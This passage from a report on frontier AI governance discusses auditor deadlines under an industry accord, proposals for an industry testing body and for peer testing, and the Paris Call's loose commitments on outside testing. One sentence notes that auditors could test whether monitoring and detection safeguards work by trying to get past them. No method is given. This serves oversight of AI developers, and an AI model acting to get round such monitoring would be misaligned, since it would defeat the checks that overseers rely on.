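The order of the deadlines is also a problem, because a company has to hire its auditor a month before it has to have the standards that the auditor will presumably check. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, a reviewer finds a similar fault in *A blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for national rules. The reviewer objects that the plan looks like a list of duties, although its audits and evaluations depend on earlier steps that it leaves out. An auditor hired before the standards exist might help to write them, which would be useful but would leave the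 auditor checking its own work.

Even a thorough compliance review can show only whether a company ran a promised test, not whether the test was too easy. An auditor under the accord could go further, because the accord also covers whether monitoring and detection work, but only if the company lets the auditor try to get past those safeguards.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluators "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The tools she listed include standards for measurement, ways to tell outsiders about a failed check, and an obligation to fix what is wrong. The accord has a version of that obligation, which the company's own board enforces.

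Some companies have discussed stronger arrangements. Rubio-Licht reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were talking about an industry standards body that would test models before release. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, had proposed one in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. Elon Musk suggested that rivals test each other's models. Competitors would have the skill and a motive to test thoroughly, but also a motive to exaggerate what they found. Under either plan, companies would no longer choose their own testers, as they can under the accord.

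The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from 9 November 2026, is looser still. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google, Meta, the United States or China. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The alerts would be useful, but the wording on testing is hardly firmer than at Seoul two and a half years earlier, when companies promised external evaluations "as appropriate".

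Despite its gaps, researchers may learn more about cause and effect from the accord than they did from the earlier promises. Illinois won't require audits until 2028, and no other American law in the table requires one. xAI and Nvidia have less of a record of outside scrutiny than Anthropic or OpenAI. If either hires a serious auditor in the last weeks of December 2026 and gives it real access, the accord will be the most obvious explanation.
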